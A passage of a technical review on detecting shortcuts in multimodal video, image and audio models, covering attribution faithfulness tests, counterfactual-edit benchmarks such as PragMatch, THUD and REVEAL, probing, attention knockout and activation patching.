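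InterSHAP, which treats whole modalities as players and generates no edits, detected the shortcuts almost as well. The edits' main advantage is showing a reviewer where to look. The edited region overlapped the corner mark with an IoU of 0.97 and the hospital marking with an IoU of 0.84.

These shortcuts are detectable only when they are rare. A model that labels all praise sarcastic and all complaints sincere uses only the text for every clip, so none of its decisions looks unusual. By contrast, if only a few clips contained smiles, the correct model's decisions on those clips could look unusual, because the smile reverses the meaning of the words. A reviewer would then see those valid decisions but not the shortcut. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts can go unnoticed and that legitimate inputs can look unusual.

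Of the methods above, only Pollard and Wray's was tested mainly on video.

| Method | What it scores | What it requires | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollard and Wray | Frames and words | Scores for the answer letters | Four sets of video questions |
| MultiSHAP, Wang and Wang | Patch–word pairs | Output scores | Still images only |
| MultiViz, Liang and colleagues | Features and pairs | Gradients | One video data set out of six |
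| FL-I²MoE, Kim and colleagues | Features and pairs | A new fusion step and training | Still images only |
| Counterfactual Modality Attribution, Hasić and colleagues | Modalities and edited regions | Output scores and image and text generators | Still images only |

### Attention maps

Attention weights are easier to obtain because an open model already calculates them. They can be displayed over the frames, but the brightest areas may not be the reason for the answer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces the dispute over using attention as an explanation, which began with text models. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could produce the same predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing words with high attention often changed little, while removing words with low attention sometimes did serious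 damage.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year that attention can still be useful, depending on what people want from an explanation. According to Kadem and Zheng, the reply distinguishes plausibility (whether an explanation makes sense to a person) from faithfulness (whether it correctly describes what the model used). An attention map can be plausible without being faithful. It may suggest which frames to test, but showing that they mattered requires changing the input, or something inside the network as attention knockout does, and measuring the effect.

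In video, for example, a map of JustAsk's attention would have shown some frames brighter than others, even though the model hardly relied on the difference.

### Testing the explanation

Plausibility is easy to judge by eye, but faithfulness needs a separate test, and a simple one is parameter randomisation. The tester replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and calculates the attributions again. The random model has learned nothing, so if its attribution map looks much the same as the original, the original probably reflects the picture rather than the model's decision. An explanation that mainly traces the outlines of people, for example, could look convincing and still fail this test. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CERD*, summarise earlier research in which some methods' attributions barely changed after randomisation. Passing the test shows only that the map depends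 on the trained weights, not that it identifies the right features.

Remove-and-retrain tests whether the highest-ranked features carry useful information. The tester removes them from every training and test example and trains a new model on what remains. If the ranking is good, the new model should be less accurate than one trained after random removal. The new model is trained on examples with gaps, so gaps in the test examples are not unfamiliar to it. In the benchmark that Wan and colleagues cite, many common ranking methods did no better than a random ranking.

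That result needs careful interpretation because retraining changes the model under investigation. If the original model used a caption and ignored a face that carried the same information, the new model could learn to use the face and lose no accuracy, even though the explanation of the original model was right. The positions of the gaps may also help the new model by encoding the answer, as a selector's mask can. For a large video-language model, training a new copy for each attribution method would also take a lot of compute.

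Deletion curves test a feature ranking without retraining the model. The tester hides the highest-ranked 5% of features, then 10% and so on, and plots the score at each step alongside a curve for features hidden in random order. The score should fall sooner with a good ranking than with a random order. Kim and colleagues hid between 5% and 30% of features, and on all three data sets, hiding the highest-ranked features lowered the score more than hiding random ones.

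Their test of feature pairs was less convincing. They drew all the pairs from features that already ranked highly, then compared the pairs that had the highest interaction scores to random pairs from the same pool. The table shows the results for the part of the model meant to detect synergy, with 5% of the pairs hidden.

| Data | Nothing hidden | Random pairs hidden | Highest-scoring pairs hidden |
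|---|---|---|---|
| Film posters and plots (F1 score) | 67.9 | 57.0 | 56.0 |
| App screenshots and layouts (accuracy) | 54.8 | 51.4 | 48.0 |
| Tweets with images (accuracy) | 70.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 |

The paper reports a larger drop for the highest-scoring pairs on every data set, but there was no such difference on the tweets. On each of the other two data sets, the difference comes from a single trained model. Most of the drop on the film data came from hiding important features, whichever pairs they belonged to.

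Deletion curves have the same problem as other methods that use blank inputs. Comparing them with random deletion helps because both versions contain the same number of blanks, but the arrangement of the blanks can still matter. Ten black frames in a row look like an interruption, while ten scattered ones look like flicker. Redundancy can also make the curves misleading. If any one of 20 frames is enough, the score stays level until all 20 are deleted, even if the method ranked them correctly. Kadem and Zheng describe the same problem inside networks, where removing one of two components with the same function has little effect but removing both has a large effect.

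A steeper deletion curve for one model than for another is also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues regard the larger drops in their own model as evidence of more faithful explanations, but the drops could equally mean that the model is more fragile. Deletion curves are more useful for comparing several explanations of the same model.

### Models whose reasoning is known

These tests compare an explanation with the model's reaction to damaged inputs, because normally nobody knows how the model reached its answer. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) instead used models trained to follow a rule that the researchers could verify. Each picture shows a grid of coloured shapes, with a question such as how many red squares are to the left of the blue circle. One data set also has red squares elsewhere in the grid, so counting every red square gives the wrong answer. The other has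 none elsewhere, so a model can ignore "to the left of the blue circle" and still be right.

The same network, MDETR, was trained separately on each set. Both models answered the test questions from their own set perfectly, but the second scored 49% on the first set. On counting questions with two position requirements, each involving both colour and shape, it scored 8%, while it still correctly answered every question about colour and shape alone. These results show that the second model matches the named objects but ignores their positions. A faithful explanation should reveal this difference between the models.

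Belsare and colleagues measured what share of each explanation's weight fell on the objects named in the question and located in the right place. MultiViz gave about 0.44 for both models. MultiSHAP gave 0.62 for the model that used positions and 0.69 for the one that ignored them. DIME spread its weight so widely that it covered the right objects partly by chance. The researchers conclude that none of the three methods reliably exposes the shortcut.

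The MultiViz result strongly supports that conclusion, since its maps also barely overlapped the objects, with an IoU below 0.05. The case against MultiSHAP is weaker because all the red squares in the shortcut data are in the right place. A faithful explanation of the shortcut model should therefore put its weight there too. The two models should differ clearly only on pictures with red squares elsewhere.

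MultiSHAP also gave weight to those other red squares when explaining the model that used positions. Belsare and colleagues count this as an error, arguing that changing such a square cannot affect the answer. Deleting one would not change the answer, but moving it to the left of the blue circle would. MultiSHAP also hides words as well as patches. When "to the left of the blue circle" is hidden, the remaining question is about all the red squares, so each one affects the count. Some of the weight on the other squares may therefore be correct by MultiSHAP's own definition, even if it doesn't help someone asking about the complete question.

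The researchers also evaluate methods that give one interaction score for a whole data set, and they criticize EMAP for finding a large interaction in the shortcut model. But EMAP was right to find one, because matching the words "red squares" to red squares in a picture requires both inputs, even though the rule is a shortcut. The researchers also expect the interaction to grow when a question adds more position requirements, but InterSHAP's score fell from 0.92 with one requirement to 0.63 with three. This drop may not be an error, because harder questions can have more predictable answers. In sparse grids with three requirements, for instance, the answer was "1" 37% of the time.

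GridVQA-X uses simple still images and does not test reasoning about time, but its design would transfer to video. A tester could train one model on sarcasm clips where the channel logo always matches the face and another on clips where the logo is random. The tester would first use clips with mismatched logos to confirm which cue each model follows. A faithful attribution on those same clips should then credit the cue that the model follows.

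## Editing the inputs to break a correlation

If an attribution suggests that a model relied on a channel logo, the most direct way to check is to change the logo and run the clip again. This kind of controlled change to one input is called a counterfactual edit. The tester knows the correct answer before and after the edit, so the result shows whether the model did what the task requires. Blanking out a frame is less informative because a clip with its evidence missing may have no correct answer.

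In the sarcasm clips from two television channels, each channel's logo always appears with the same facial expression. The table shows how three models would label one clip of a speaker giving praise with a flat face, before and after two edits.

| Version | Correct answer | Model comparing face and words | Model comparing logo and words | Model using only words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Sarcastic | Sarcastic | Sarcastic | Sarcastic |
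| Logo changed | Sarcastic | Sarcastic | Sincere | Sarcastic |
| Face changed to a smile | Sincere | Sincere | Sarcastic | Sarcastic |

All three models label the original correctly. Changing the logo makes the second model give the wrong label, but not the third, which doesn't use the video at all. Only the first model labels all three versions correctly. To catch both of the other models, the test needs an edit that should change the answer and one that should not.

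### Scoring the versions together

*PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) applies both kinds of edit to sarcasm in still images with captions. It cites Kamath and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained to reject captions with an altered meaning also gave lower scores to rewordings that kept the meaning, because the models had learned to react to the presence of an edit.

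In PragMatch, each of 1,000 images has a sarcastic caption, a literal description and a mismatched caption taken from a similar-looking image. Replacing the sarcastic caption with either of the others changes the correct answer. Other edits add or remove surface cues, such as hashtags, and should not change the correct answer.

Joint scoring, like consistent accuracy on CLAVI, requires the model to be right on every version. Random guessing would pass 25% of pairs and 12.5% of sets of three. InternVL2.5-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Idefics2-8B correctly rejected 96% to 99% of the mismatched captions but recognised only 8% to 14% of the sarcastic ones. They score slightly above chance on individual captions but get only 7.4%, 13.4% and 10.2% of pairs right, because they nearly always answer no. People got 85.8% of the individual items and 71.5% of the pairs right.

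A model can get a low paired score even when it can distinguish the two versions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's numerical scores had an AUROC of 90%, meaning that a random sarcastic example would outscore a random non-sarcastic one 90% of the time, but the model's threshold for answering yes was far too high. A tester who can read the scores should therefore also count how often the edit moves the score in the right direction.

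### Building the pairs

1. List the cues that the model might be using by accident.
2. For each cue, make one version that changes the cue but not the evidence, and another that changes the evidence but not the cue.
3. Ask people who have not seen the intended answers to answer every version, and drop the items on which they disagree.
4. Run all versions with the same prompt, number of frames and grader, and score them jointly.

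The third step matters most when the label depends on judgment. In PragMatch, two annotators agreed on 77.5% of their sarcasm judgments, and a model's error means little when people disagree about the correct label.

The first step is limited by what the tester thinks of. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, describe a way to find unexpected cues in models that rank images by how well they match a text. Their system captions every image in a collection and lists the objects, settings and expressions in the captions. It then compares how often each item appears in the model's top-ranked images and in the whole collection:

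over-representation = share of top-ranked images with the item − share of all images with the item

In a search of a collection of faces for "person", smiling was 12.3 percentage points more common among one model's top results than in the whole collection. In a second collection, it was 6.0 points more common. Across several models, 14 of 15 such associations had the same direction in both collections.

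The captions can be wrong without reversing the result. If the captioner mentions a smile in 80% of the images that have one and 10% of those that don't, a true difference of 20 points will appear as (0.8 − 0.1) × 20, or 14 points. This assumes the captioner has the same error rates in the top-ranked images as elsewhere.

SPELUNKA works on still images, but the same comparison would work for the frames that a video selector keeps and those it discards. An item that is over-represented in the kept frames is only a candidate for a spurious cue. It may be relevant, as a knife is to a question about a knife, or it may be harmless and simply tend to appear alongside the real cue. The edit has to determine which explanation is correct.

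### Exchanging sound and image

Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, test models that take a still image, a sound clip and a written question. The conflict is between sound and image, not between video and text. Their condition for valid use is that only the modality the question refers to may affect the answer:

p(answer | question, relevant input, other input) = p(answer | question, relevant input, any replacement for the other input)

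To test this, they take two real examples that share a question but have different answers, and pair each image with each sound. For the question "Is there a cello sound?", the correct answer depends only on the sound. The margin in the table is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The values are invented.

| Image | Sound | Correct answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cello | Cello | Yes | +3 |
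| Cello | Trumpet | No | +1 |
| Trumpet | Cello | Yes | −1 |
| Trumpet | Trumpet | No | −3 |

This model is right on both original examples and wrong on both mixtures. Changing the sound from cello to trumpet lowers the margin by 2, whichever image is present, and changing the image lowers it by 4. When the drops differ between the two rows, Ma and Lin average them. The Shortcut Index is the image's share of the total:

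Shortcut Index = |image effect| / (|sound effect| + |image effect|) = 4 / (2 + 4) = 0.67

For a question about sound, the index should be 0. On MUSIC-AVQA, the set of questions about musical performances, it was 0.48 for Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.50 for HumanOmniV2 and 0.55 for MiniCPM-o-2.6. The image therefore influenced these models' answers about as much as the sound did. For questions about the image, the index should be 1, and the same models scored 0.72 to 0.80.

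The index also depends on the questions. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.29 on AVQA, a set of questions about everyday sounds, because the sound affected its answers more on that set and the image affected them less. In ordinary video, a visible cello is reasonable evidence of a cello sound, so using the image is a fault only if the question asks what can be heard.

A model can have an index of 0 without meeting the condition. If the image raises the margin with one sound and lowers it by the same amount with the other, the average effect is zero even though the image matters in both cases. Ma and Lin therefore also report the image effect for each sound separately. The index is also unreliable when both effects are tiny, because it then divides one small, noisy number by another and can come out anywhere between 0 and 1.

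For video and text, a tester could swap subtitles between clips instead of sound. The subtitles should not affect a model's answer about the colour of someone's coat, and the picture should not affect its answer about what someone said. These mixtures would also show which input a model follows when either would normally be enough. Questions that need both inputs are harder to test this way, because neither original answer necessarily fits the mixture. Ma and Lin leave those mixtures out. In the sarcasm data the rule supplies the label, but people would have to judge each mixture of real clips.

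### Shifting, muting and swapping sound

*When Vision Speaks for Sound* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) also tests sound against picture, using video. Its test, THUD, starts from home videos of accidents, such as falls and breakages, where the picture strongly suggests a sound. The researchers then move the soundtrack earlier or later, silence it, or replace it with the sound of a different video.

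They kept an event only if it met two conditions. Three models had to place it within 0.8 seconds of one another in the picture, or in overlapping groups of frames, and a person had to place its sound within 0.5 seconds of one model's estimate. People reviewed the disagreements. They also discarded replacement soundtracks that were obviously unrelated or too similar to the original. The table shows percentage accuracy on original and edited clips.

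| Model | Timing: original | Shifted | Presence: original | Muted | Match: original | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.9 | 46.5 | 100.0 | 13.4 | 93.6 | 18.3 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 83.8 | 13.7 | 100.0 | 19.0 | 95.8 | 4.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Omni | 35.9 | 26.8 | 66.2 | 4.2 | 88.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 100.0 | 1.4 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 75.4 | 37.3 |
| Ming-Omni-2.0 | 54.2 | 20.1 | 95.7 | 54.9 | 90.1 | 15.5 |
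| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.9 | 9.9 | 99.3 | 2.1 | 89.4 | 15.3 |

Qwen3-Omni was right about the timing of every original clip because it almost always answered that sound and picture were synchronised. Five of the six models described sounds that matched the picture for more than 80% of the silent clips. The prompt for those clips was "Describe the audio you hear in this video", which implies that there is sound, so its wording may have caused some of the errors.

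Wen and colleagues summarise each model by its average drop from original to edited clips. This favours models that do badly on the originals. Nemotron-3-Omni has the smallest drop, 46.6 points, partly because it judged the timing correctly in only 35.9% of the original clips.

They also score the two versions separately, so it's uncertain how often a model gets both right. If each shifted clip has its original in the test, Qwen3-Omni got both right in exactly 1.4% of the timing pairs, since it never missed an original. Gemini's figure could be anywhere from 1.4% to 46.5%, depending on how much its correct answers on the two versions overlapped.

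GPT-5.5 received only the frames, because the interface used did not accept a video's sound. It still reported that an impact sound lined up with a man's fall, in a clip whose sound was 2.39 seconds late. A model's description of a sound is therefore poor evidence that it used the audio. The same caution seems sensible when a model describes what a video shows.

### Changing the video under a fixed question

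*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) tests models on videos that don't match what the text suggests. In one of the five parts of the benchmark, REVEAL, the question describes steps of a recipe and asks which came first, which came last, or in what order they happened. The wording suggests the usual order, such as cutting before cooking. The researchers keep the question the same but reorder the video's segments, make every frame black, or replace the video with an unrelated one. For black and unrelated videos, the correct response is that the video doesn't show the action.

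The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column gives the share of each model's errors, across all three conditions, in which it chose the answer that would have been right for the original video.

| | Reordered | Black | Unrelated | Errors giving the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.9 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 9.3 | 72.4 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.5 | 56.8 | 27.8 | 56.3 |
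| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.0 | 14.9 | 19.2 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 13.6 | 14.2 | 17.1 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.4 | 15.6 | 23.0 | 64.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 17.2 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 62.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always answered from the text when the video was black, but it usually followed the video when the segments were in an unusual order. GPT-5-nano was the best at recognising a black video but was wrong on three-quarters of the reordered ones. How often a model guesses without the video therefore doesn't show which input it follows when the video and text disagree, and only the reordered videos test that.

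The last column should be read alongside each model's accuracy, because Gemini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B have similar shares (68% and 70%) but Qwen makes far more errors. If those shares held for reordered videos alone, Gemini would give the usual answer on about 21% of them and Qwen on about 59%. The main results also lack scores for the same questions on the original videos, so they don't show how many pairs each model got right. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

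Another part of REVEAL edits the text but not the video. Each prompt includes a claim of expertise and a false statement about the clip, such as that someone minced food when they sliced it, then a question about whether the statement is true. People rejected 89.6% of the false claims and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9%. The other ten models rejected between 25.5% and 48.1%, less than the 50% expected by chance. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that they included no matching true claims, so they can't separate deference to the user from a general tendency to agree. If models got credit only for judging both the true and false versions correctly, a model that always agrees would score zero. Results on the true claims alone would then show whether a model that did badly was agreeing with everything.

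### Wrong options that match a shortcut

A tester can sometimes find a conflict between evidence and shortcut in unedited video. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding*, collected 320 such cases in a benchmark called S-MME, with videos that average 15 minutes. Each case must meet three conditions:

- The full video contains enough evidence for exactly one correct answer.
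- A restricted view, either the question alone or one short clip, is not enough to determine that answer.
- The restricted view makes a particular wrong option plausible.

In 148 cases, the misleading view is the wording of the question and options. In the other 172, it is a clip that is related to the question but incomplete. For instance, an early scene might show a neighbour taking a parcel, and a later one might show him giving it back. If the question asks who ends up with the parcel, a model that relies on the early scene would choose the neighbour.

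Annotators mark the evidence and the wrong option that matches the shortcut, which makes a model's errors easier to interpret. Random errors would be spread evenly across the wrong options, so if the model chooses the one that matches the shortcut much more often than the others, the shortcut is a likely cause.

Liang and colleagues argue that choosing the marked option when the full video is available shows that the model failed to use the evidence. But a model that samples a few dozen frames from a 15-minute video may never receive the decisive scene. Before drawing this conclusion, the tester should check that at least one sampled frame falls inside the marked evidence span. Running the model on the restricted view alone would also help, because the wrong option that people judged tempting may not be the one the model chooses from that view.

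S-MME uses unedited video, so there are no edits for a model to detect. But each case lacks a matched version in which only the misleading cue is different, so other difficulties in the question could also explain an error.

### When the edit misleads

Edits can leave traces that reveal the answer. In PragMatch, a text classifier trained on the captions alone correctly classified 99.6% of individual items and 99.3% of the sarcastic and mismatched pairs. A language model wrote the literal captions, and sarcastic posts by people evidently read very differently from the other two types. Joint scoring doesn't prevent this, because the style of each caption is enough to identify its label.

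Training a small classifier on the edited input alone is a useful check before testing any model. A better design pairs every input with both answers, as CLAVI does. Ma and Lin's grid pairs each image, the input that should not matter, once with yes and once with no.

An edit can also change more than the intended feature. PragMatch adds words such as "ironic" to captions that aren't sarcastic and treats the correct answer as unchanged, but a reader might reasonably take the new caption as sarcastic. Swapping a soundtrack changes the source of the sound and usually its timing too, so a model could detect the mismatch without recognising either sound. Software that turns a flat face into a smile may also disturb the lighting or the movement of the lips. One safeguard is to process a second copy with the same software but keep the expression flat. If the model's answer changes on that copy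 too, the processing may be responsible.

REVEAL shows how difficult it can be to rule out side effects of editing the input. One part of it covers most of each frame and spreads the visible strips over several frames, so the model must combine them. On questions about time, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74% to 8%, while people still correctly answered 97% of the questions they had got right on the original videos. The model might have failed to combine the frames, or the black strips themselves might have lowered its accuracy.

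To separate the two explanations, Sethuraman and colleagues cut pictures into quarters and showed them either one after another or together in a grid. Gemini scored 40% with the sequence and 76% with the grid, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 4% and 48%. They conclude that the models have trouble combining information over time. But if the grid puts each quarter back in its place, it restores an ordinary picture, which removes both the unusual appearance and the need to combine frames. Asking about an object that lies entirely in one quarter would be a stronger control. If a model could answer that question from the sequence but couldn't answer a question about two quarters, it would have a problem with combining them.

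### Training on edited pairs

Developers can also train a model on edited examples, which is most useful if the gain extends to clips and edits outside the training data. Ma and Lin trained a model on 6,176 examples, most of them from complete grids, and labelled each combination by the modality its question is about. They kept all test questions and media out of the training set. On 128 groups of new questions about sound, the Shortcut Index fell from 0.559 to 0.224. When sound and image conflicted, the share of the model's written answers that followed the sound rose by 13.7 points.

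The improvement extended to other data. On AVQA's everyday sounds, the index fell from 0.392 to 0.218, and accuracy on unedited examples rose from 68.3% to 82.2%. On AVHBench, a test of whether models report things that are not there, accuracy at judging whether a visible object can be heard rose from 61.9% to 67.7%. However, AVHBench includes clips with swapped sound, so it partly resembles the training edits.

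The labels on edited examples strongly affect what a model learns. Ma and Lin trained a model to report a mismatch whenever sound and image came from different clips. On new conflicting examples, about a third of its outputs reported a mismatch instead of answering yes or no. Only 33.6% followed the sound, down from 42.8% before training. The same method reached 61.3% when the labels were based on the relevant modality. The first model had learned to detect the edit, which the full grid discourages because yes and no each label one original and one mixture. Knowing that a clip has been edited therefore does not help to predict the answer.

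Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni to detect the mismatch itself. They used mainly pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, about original and shifted clips, and mixed in general video questions. Accuracy on timing rose from 34.3%, about what a model would get by always answering "synchronised" on equal numbers of synchronised, early and late clips, to 83.1%. On VGGSoundSync, a separate collection of videos, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 56.4%, so part of the gain carried over to new material. Scores on four general benchmarks changed by −0.3 to +3.0 points.

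The training on timing only marginally improved the model's results on muted and swapped clips. Those results improved substantially only after Wen and colleagues added examples of both kinds to the training data. Learning to notice one broken correlation evidently did not teach the model to check the sound in general, so a test of such training should hold out at least one kind of edit as well as a set of new videos.

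## Tracing video information inside the model

If a model gives the same answer after an edit turns a flat face into a smile, its output doesn't show where the evidence was lost. The vision encoder may never have represented the smile. The information may have stayed in the video tokens without reaching the text tokens, or it may have reached them and been outweighed by a strong link between praise and sarcasm. REVEAL and similar tests can't separate these cases because they only change inputs and compare outputs.

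Telling them apart requires the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Researchers can read and change these only in open models. Most of the results below come from models with about 7 billion parameters, and larger commercial systems may work differently.

### Reading information out with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the model's hidden states. To find out whether a model encodes a smile, a tester would:

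1. Run the model on many clips labelled "flat" or "smile" and save the hidden states at one layer.
2. Train a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the label from those states.
3. Test the classifier on new videos with different speakers.
4. Repeat for each layer.

High probe accuracy shows that a simple rule can extract something that correlates with the label. It doesn't show that the model uses that information, or that the probe found the intended property. For example, if each face always appears with the same channel logo, the probe may be detecting the logo instead of the face.

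*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) gives an extreme example. It tests VideoViT, a 12-layer network that classifies video without text, on two ten-second bowling clips, one of a strike and one of a gutter ball. Probes told the clips apart with 100% accuracy from the first layer on. Chereddy calls this result misleading because the clips differ in many superficial ways, and a probe needs only one of those differences to tell them apart.

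More data doesn't remove the problem if the images are simple. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counting Circuits* that a linear probe can count dots in synthetic images with over 99% accuracy before Qwen2.5-VL-7B has processed the images. The model counted correctly only 76% of the time.

Motion is especially hard to probe, because a moving object also changes position. A probe might work out a ball's speed from features that record only where the ball is. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, rule out this explanation with 3,000 synthetic videos of a white ball on a grey background. For each feature and video, they calculate a covariance over the frames:

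C = average of (activation − mean activation) × (speed − mean speed)

The starting positions are random and extend far beyond the screen, so the ball is equally likely to be at any visible point in every frame. A feature that depends only on the ball's current position therefore has the same expected activation in every frame, and its C averages zero across videos. If the average differs reliably from zero, the feature must depend on something other than the ball's current position.

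With this test, Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich found such features in all three video encoders they examined (VideoMAE, V-JEPA2 and TimeSformer) and none in DINOv2, which processes each image separately. The test doesn't identify what a feature encodes, since other properties of the motion can vary with speed. It also doesn't show that the feature matters. When the researchers erased the flagged features and tested how well the models classified actions, the results were mixed, with no general advantage over erasing static features.

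### Blocking the path from video to words

Attention knockout tests whether the model needs a particular connection. The tester sets the match scores for the chosen connections to minus infinity before the network turns them into attention weights, so those weights become zero. The tester then measures how much the probability of the answer changes.

Interpreting a knockout result requires knowing which tokens lost access to which others, and in which layers. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026), for instance, specifies the layer or answer token at which it starts blocking access to the image. It keeps the model's earlier states, so words that have already taken in visual information still hold it. If blocking access late has no effect, the model no longer needs direct access to the image, but it may still depend on visual information it took in earlier.

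*Causality Matters* (Shi, Long and colleagues, 2025) used knockout on the 28-layer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with questions about the order, speed and direction of events. It blocked five layers at a time. The table gives the change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Blocked connection | Where the effect was largest | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Frames to earlier frames | Around layer 10 | −4 to −6 |
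| Question words to frames | Around layer 15 | More than −10 on one of four task types |
| Final token to question words | Later layers | More than −40 on two task types |
| Final token to frames | No layer | Near 0 |

The model seems to compare frames, pass the result to the words of the question, and then answer from those words. In a further experiment that supports this, Shi and colleagues removed all the video tokens from layer 20 onwards, and accuracy on NExT-QA stayed at 75.1%.

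They also let the question words attend to only one of the four groups of frames. On multiple-choice questions, using only the first group lowered the probability of the correct answer by more than 8 points, while using only the last usually lowered it by less than 2. Each frame can attend to earlier frames but not to later ones, so the last group can contain information from the whole clip. High attention to the last frame may therefore show where the model stored the evidence rather than where it appeared in the video. The last frames don't hold all the information, though, since restricting the question to them throughout layers 10 to 20 lowered accuracy on NExT-QA to 71.9%.

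In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) found a similar sequence in LLaVA-NeXT-7B after training it on video. They blocked nine layers at a time because information can bypass a narrower block through residual connections, which carry each token's state from one layer to the next. A small effect from a narrow block is therefore weak evidence that a connection is unimportant.

Blocking attention between frames throughout the first half of the network lowered accuracy by 18.0 points on questions about scene changes and 60.8 points on counting moving objects. With attention blocked, the model described a person standing up as sitting down. In a layer-by-layer version of the test, the original image model was mostly unaffected, so the video-trained model had probably learned to rely on these connections. But the researchers tested only questions that the model had already answered correctly,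 so any disturbance could only lower its accuracy.

They then kept only the 42% of connections that seemed important. The model's accuracy on TVBench, a test of temporal understanding, was 51.2%, compared with 51.5% for the intact model and 40.1% when the same share of connections was kept at random. The chosen connections are therefore enough for about the same overall score, although the model may not get the same questions right.

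Knockout also increases the weights on the tokens that aren't blocked, because the weights must still add up to one. In the QUAG example, a word gave weights of 0.5 and 0.1 to two frames, which left 0.4 for everything else. Blocking both frames removes the video and raises that 0.4 to 1, making the weights on the remaining tokens two and a half times as large. The network may never have encountered this state in training, and the disruption can cause part of the drop in accuracy.

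### Answer options as the entry point

Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, examined which parts of a prompt receive information from the video. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B 16 frames from a video and two Italian descriptions that differed in one detail, such as whether a cockroach or a loud noise upset a girl. The data contain 4,800 pairs of descriptions for 100 videos, divided equally among spatial, causal and temporal questions.

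The researchers blocked different parts of the text from the video in every layer. They scored each full description by adding the log-probabilities of its tokens, and counted the higher-scoring description as the model's choice. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Text blocked from the video | Qwen, spatial | Qwen, causal | LLaVA, spatial | LLaVA, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
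| Instruction | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Option A | −5.0 | −7.9 | −7.9 | −8.8 |
| Option B | −2.6 | −4.9 | −6.5 | −8.5 |
| Instruction and both options | −11.8 | −15.5 | −10.6 | −12.6 |
| Response | −0.4 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +0.2 |

Adding the video raised accuracy on these questions by 13 to 19 points over text alone. Blocking the instruction and options together removed roughly 80% to 90% of that gain, so most of the useful visual information entered through the prompt, mainly the options. The response hardly needed direct access to the video.

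Small average changes can hide larger effects on individual answers. Blocking the instruction changed 8.2% of Qwen's spatial answers, but corrections and new errors cancelled out.

The instruction was always "Choose the correct description", which gives the model nothing specific to look for. Kim, Kim and Han used some questions that named an object, such as a grey cube whose direction the model had to report. For these questions, visual information went first to the words of the question and then to the correct option. The route therefore depends on how the prompt divides the task, and visual information doesn't always enter the text through the options.

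Testa and colleagues also blocked individual types of word within the options. Blocking nouns was consistently among the changes that lowered the descriptions' scores most, which the researchers interpret as a sign that nouns anchor the text to visible things. But the scores fell for both true and false descriptions, and equal drops would not change the model's choice. A description may also contain more nouns than verbs or prepositions, so blocking nouns may block more tokens. In LLaVA, the largest drops often came from blocking the words that distinguished the two descriptions, which is more direct evidence about the choice.

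The temporal results need more caution. When the models answered with a letter, they got 77% and 73% of these questions right. Scoring full sentences gave 43% and 44%, below the 50% expected by chance. Wording seems to be partly responsible. Without the video, Qwen was right on 82% of items whose correct description contained "before" and 42% of those with "after". On "while" items, the largest group, the two models scored 13% and 17% even with the video. Knockout on these items may therefore trace a preference for certain sentences as much as the use of video. Testers should check that a score agrees with the model's normal answers before tracing it through the network.

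### Copying a state from one clip into another

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another input. A tester could use it on the sarcasm clips as follows:

1. Make two clips with the same words of praise, one with a flat face and one with a smile.
2. Run the model on the flat-faced clip and save its hidden states.
3. Run it on the smiling clip, but at one layer replace the states of chosen tokens with the saved ones.
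4. Measure how far the output moves towards the output for the flat face.

share recovered = (patched score − smile score) / (flat score − smile score)

If the sarcasm score is +2 with the flat face, −2 with the smile and +1 in the patched run, the patch recovers 3/4 of the difference. Patching the video tokens and the text tokens separately at each layer shows when the information moves between them.

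Che and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100 pairs of images that showed different numbers of dots in the same layout. Before layer 15, copying the image tokens reliably changed the model's count to that of the other image. From layer 15 on, that effect fell sharply, while copying the last token of the prompt became more effective, peaking at layer 23. Copying the words of the question had almost no effect. The prompt offered no answer options, and the number apparently went straight from the image tokens to the last token of the prompt.

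A patch transfers every difference between the two inputs. If the original sarcasm clips differ in both logo and face, copying the video tokens transfers both differences. Patching therefore requires the same counterfactual edits that separate the two cues in an output test.

Chereddy patched VideoViT using only two clips, the strike and the gutter ball. The difference between their internal states grew from about 75 at layer 5 to over 250 at the last layer. Copying the attention blocks' outputs from the strike run into the gutter-ball run recovered part of that difference. The MLP blocks, which process each token separately, appeared to contribute more. Chereddy concludes that attention gathers evidence and the MLPs combine it into a representation of success or failure.

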